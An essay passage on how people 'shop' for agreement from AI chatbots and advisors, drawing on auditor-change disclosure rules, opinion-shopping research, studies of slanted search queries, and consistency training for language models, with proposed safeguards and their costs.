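A board can consider advisors' refusals only if someone has recorded them. The person seeking advice can commit to counting every answer, her organization can require her to disclose them, or the company behind the chatbot can change how it responds to her. No experiment seems to have tested any of these remedies on people who are shopping for agreement. The evidence comes from related problems, especially company auditing, where US regulators have worked against opinion shopping since the 1980s.

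### Committing before the first answer

Before seeing any answers, the director could write down her question, which models she will ask and how many answers she will collect. She could then use every answer she collects. She should also decide in advance what counts as a yes. The approval she eventually got was conditional on the office monitoring error rates, and someone who reads such an answer before deciding whether it counts as a yes can classify it however suits her.

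Suppose she collects five answers about a plan that is equally likely to be good or bad. She can follow the majority or count a single yes as approval. The table uses the chatbot with a fixed leaning and the neutral advisors from the earlier calculations, who each approve 70 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones.

| How she uses the five answers | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is good |
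|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent advisors | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Best of independent advisors | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |
| Majority of one chatbot's answers | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Best of one chatbot's answers | 85% | 56% | 60% |

The answers are the same under both rules, so the whole difference comes from what she does with the noes. With independent advisors, a good plan wins a majority with probability

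10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

where the three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five yeses.

Her board would learn even more from the full count. If the advisors are independent, each yes cancels one no, so three yeses and two noes justify 70 percent confidence, the same as a single yes. Five yeses justify nearly 99 percent. One yes and four noes justify only 7 percent, but someone who goes by the most favorable answer would report them as an approval.

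Baumann's team similarly advises researchers who label texts with AI to register the model, prompt and settings in advance. But the director could first try a dozen wordings at home, find one that gets approval from most of her chosen models, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests a remedy in its title, which is to register the question for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can test wordings on it beforehand. She could still guess its answers from those of its predecessor, though Bo and colleagues found that newer models judged algorithms quite differently from older ones.

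She could also lose the vote, revise the plan slightly and hold another vote. A bad plan has a 16 percent chance of winning a majority from five independent advisors, but about a 41 percent chance of winning at least one of three such votes. A new vote should therefore require a real change to the plan, and the earlier counts should stay in the file.

### What auditors' regulators tried

An independent auditor must check the accounts of every public company in the United States, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it at any time. Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, describes how this tempts companies to shop for opinions, as Broadview did, despite efforts by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to prevent it.

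A company may legitimately look for a cheaper or more competent auditor, but it can easily give that as its reason when it really wants a different opinion. Rietberg adds that an auditor may give in even without a threat of dismissal, because it knows other firms would agree.

The SEC (1988) adopted rules that year to improve what companies disclose when they change auditors. Under the requirements in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, a company must report the change within four business days and state:

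- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reelection or was dismissed;
- whether the board or one of its committees recommended or approved the decision;
- whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports was unfavorable;
- any disagreement in the last two years serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report, even if the two sides later resolved it.

A company that changes auditors must disclose any disagreements with the former auditor or state that there were none, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. The company also asks the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account. If the auditor refuses to write one, the company must disclose that.

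Companies may also have to disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor. The SEC's *Changes In and Disagreements With Accountants on Accounting and Financial Disclosure* (2007) required this of smaller companies. In a September 2008 notice that PLI, a legal education organization, reproduced on its blog, a company replacing KPMG with PricewaterhouseCoopers reported no such consultations with the new firm since the start of 2006.

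Opinion shopping seems to have continued despite these rules. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, found strong evidence of it in Britain, where companies didn't have to notify the London Stock Exchange when they changed auditors. American studies had found none, possibly because disclosure rules were stricter there. But when Lennox applied the same method to American companies, he attributed 17 percent of auditor dismissals to opinion shopping.

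In the dismissals Lennox attributed to shopping, the change reduced the estimated chance of an unfavorable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. In the rest, it raised the chance by almost 2 points, which helps explain why studies that combined all dismissals had found no clear improvement. However, he counted a dismissal as shopping whenever his estimates favored a change, so the 17 percent probably includes some companies that changed for other reasons, such as lower fees, and happened to benefit.

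Many companies have an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts and are supposed to protect shareholders. These committees approved 38 percent of the dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping and 65 percent of the others. He concludes that they objected to shopping rather than merely staying out of the decision. Yet all of these dismissals went ahead, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. The data can't show how many dismissals the committees prevented, because companies disclosed a committee's role only when the auditor left.

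Later research is mixed. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes a study of more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. The study found that they could still shop for an auditor less likely to raise warnings, despite the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, which were meant to make auditors more independent. An American Accounting Association release, apparently about the same study, reports that most of the companies did so. But *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* reports that earlier research failed to find successful shopping for clean opinions.

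A more favorable second opinion can be the right one. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that American companies avoided auditors' warnings that they might not survive by moving to another office of the same accounting firm. This was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, and those that avoided a warning this way had better-quality earnings afterwards, so the first office may often have been too strict.

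Disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't prevent shopping. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols in which investors reacted badly when a company disclosed a disagreement with its departing auditor, so readers evidently pay attention to a refusal if they hear about it.

### Records of AI consultations

An organization could require anyone who cites an AI's approval in a memo to list every consultation on the plan, with the date, model, exact wording and full answer. As with auditors, the writer would have to state explicitly if there had been no refusals. The director's board would then see three noes next to her yes and could discount the yes, as she should have.

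The auditing rules have gaps that matter more with AI. They cover the departing auditor and the new one, but not the firms that a company asked and didn't hire. Under similar rules for AI, most of a chatbot's refusals would go unreported. The auditing rules also concern changes of firm, and Cooley notes that moving to an affiliated firm counts if it is a separate legal entity. This implies that a company needn't report a move between offices of a single firm. Similarly, a list of the models consulted would leave out regenerated answers and reworded questions.

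The most important loophole can vary by place. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm, and contrasts this with earlier findings from China. An organization that doesn't know how its staff get approvals should therefore record all three methods.

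Unlike a dismissed auditor, a chatbot can't write a letter contradicting the company, so the record has to come from software that logs every attempt and that the person asking can't edit. Krafton's chief executive could delete his ChatGPT logs, and the director could avoid a log by using her own phone.

Records matter less if principals want to hear objections. McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting them to think outside the circle*, found that governance of the kind agency theory recommends made chief executives more likely to seek advice from people who probably saw strategy differently, and that this improved company performance. Agency theory addresses the risk that managers will serve themselves instead of the owners, and its usual remedies include giving managers shares and having the board monitor them closely.

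This seems to conflict with the experiment by Jonas and colleagues, in which students who expected to explain a binding choice searched more one-sidedly. Timing may explain the difference, since the students had already stated a choice, while a chief executive who owns shares has a reason to hear objections before making one. Governance also isn't randomly assigned, so executives who welcome criticism may be more willing to work under a strict board. A public official like the director has no shares, but her board could judge her partly on how many applicants the system wrongly rejected, instead of on how well she defended the plan.

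### Slanted questions and broader answers

The director also shouldn't write the question herself, even if she means to be fair. The best evidence for this comes from Leung and Urminsky, who ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned one way or the other, and the direction correlated weakly with the writer's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24).

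The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding those people hardly changed the result, so people can evidently slant a question without meaning to.

The slant of a search term affects what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky had 1,658 people search Google for one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the term, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. When participants thought they had different search terms but saw identical results, their beliefs did not differ, so the results, not the wording, caused the difference. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 had a similar effect even though they also acknowledged the opposing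 view. In another study, 52 percent of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

Searching again did not help. Participants who did a second search of their own ended up with beliefs at least as close to their original ones as those who searched once, although this study had only 130 people. It worked better to remind participants that the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. When they considered this first, the gap between the two groups was 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 points when they considered it only afterwards. Nearly halving the gap is a good result for one extra question, though Leung and Urminsky emphasize that the reminder didn't remove the effect.

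An organization can go further by having someone with no stake in the plan write the question. Or a supporter and an opponent could each write a version, with the answers to both counting equally. The director could still influence the result through the facts she gives the writer, so the writer needs to be able to talk to others in the office, including the caseworkers.

Leung and Urminsky got larger improvements by changing the tool. They built a chatbot that gave 793 people either the most relevant answer to their question about age and mental ability or a balanced answer with several perspectives, each limited to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer ended up with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 versus 3.40) and rated their answer just as useful and relevant. Search engines that mixed in broader results had similar effects. In a separate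 survey of 101 people, 84 percent were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing already did something like this, but not reliably. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons", but slanted questions about caffeine still led to slanted beliefs.

These experiments show that people take in broader information when they get it, but not that their beliefs become more accurate. Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics on which people could easily change their minds, and they warn that the results may not apply to strongly held views. A director who has already announced her plan could ignore the second half of a balanced answer, quote only the first half to her board, or ask for the benefits alone. But if the board insists on seeing whole answers, it will see an objection in a balanced one even when the verdict is yes.

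### Training a model to be consistent

Regenerating and rewording would be useless to a shopper if a model always gave the same verdict on the same plan. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to train a model to answer more consistently. They used real questions about jobs and investments in two versions, which differed only in whether the person was male or female. The model wrote several answers to each version, and the researchers scored them with a formula:

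score = α × information + β × stability, where α + β = 1

Stability is highest when the answers to both versions contain the same amount of information. The training method compares each answer's score with its group's average, then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ones like the low-scoring ones.

The average gap between the two versions fell from 0.06 to zero for job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investment questions, but neither original gap was statistically significant. Of the 51 individual questions, three had a significant gap before training and two had one afterwards, which is about as many as chance would produce. The model was also very small, with about a billion parameters.

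For anyone concerned with verdicts, a bigger problem is that the measure can miss a reversal. Prabhune and colleagues measured information by Shannon entropy, which here depends only on how often each symbol appears in the text. "Approve the plan, don't reject it" and "Reject the plan, don't approve it" contain the same words, so these opposite answers would count as perfectly consistent.

Developers could compare verdicts instead, but consistent verdicts could still be wrong. A model that approved every plan would be consistent but useless as an advisor. Too much of this training could also make a model ignore differences that matter. If the director adds that rejected applicants can appeal to a caseworker, the model should be able to change its answer. Prabhune and colleagues accept that answers should vary with relevant facts about the user.

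Consistency training also doesn't prevent model switching. If five companies each made a perfectly consistent model and the models' errors were independent, the director could still ask each model once and go by the best of the five answers.

### The costs of these safeguards

People may ask fewer honest questions if they know someone is keeping a record. A manager who suspects her office has broken the law might not ask a chatbot about it if her board, a journalist or a court could later read the conversation. She would miss a warning that might have stopped her. An organization could exempt exploratory questions from the record, but that would also let principals rehearse until they found a wording that got the answer they wanted.

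One compromise is to allow private use but give weight only to approvals from a recorded round, in which someone else writes the question and chooses the models. Rehearsing in private would then help the director much less, though it could still reassure her, and she might still use a private approval to persuade colleagues informally. The answers cost almost nothing, but someone has to spend time running the round. That time is easily justified for a plan that would be hard to reverse, but not for deciding when to send an email.

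A chatbot company could also limit how often users regenerate an answer. This would hinder people who regenerate to check whether an answer is stable, because they can't tell from one yes whether the model approves a plan 95 percent of the time or 55 percent. Many people who regenerate until the model agrees would switch to another company's model.

It might work better for the AI to generate five answers at once and show how many are yes and how many are no before any of the text. A user hoping for one yes would then also have to see the four noes, and an honest user would get the check she wanted without asking again. The company would pay for five answers instead of one, so it might offer this only when someone asks for a verdict.
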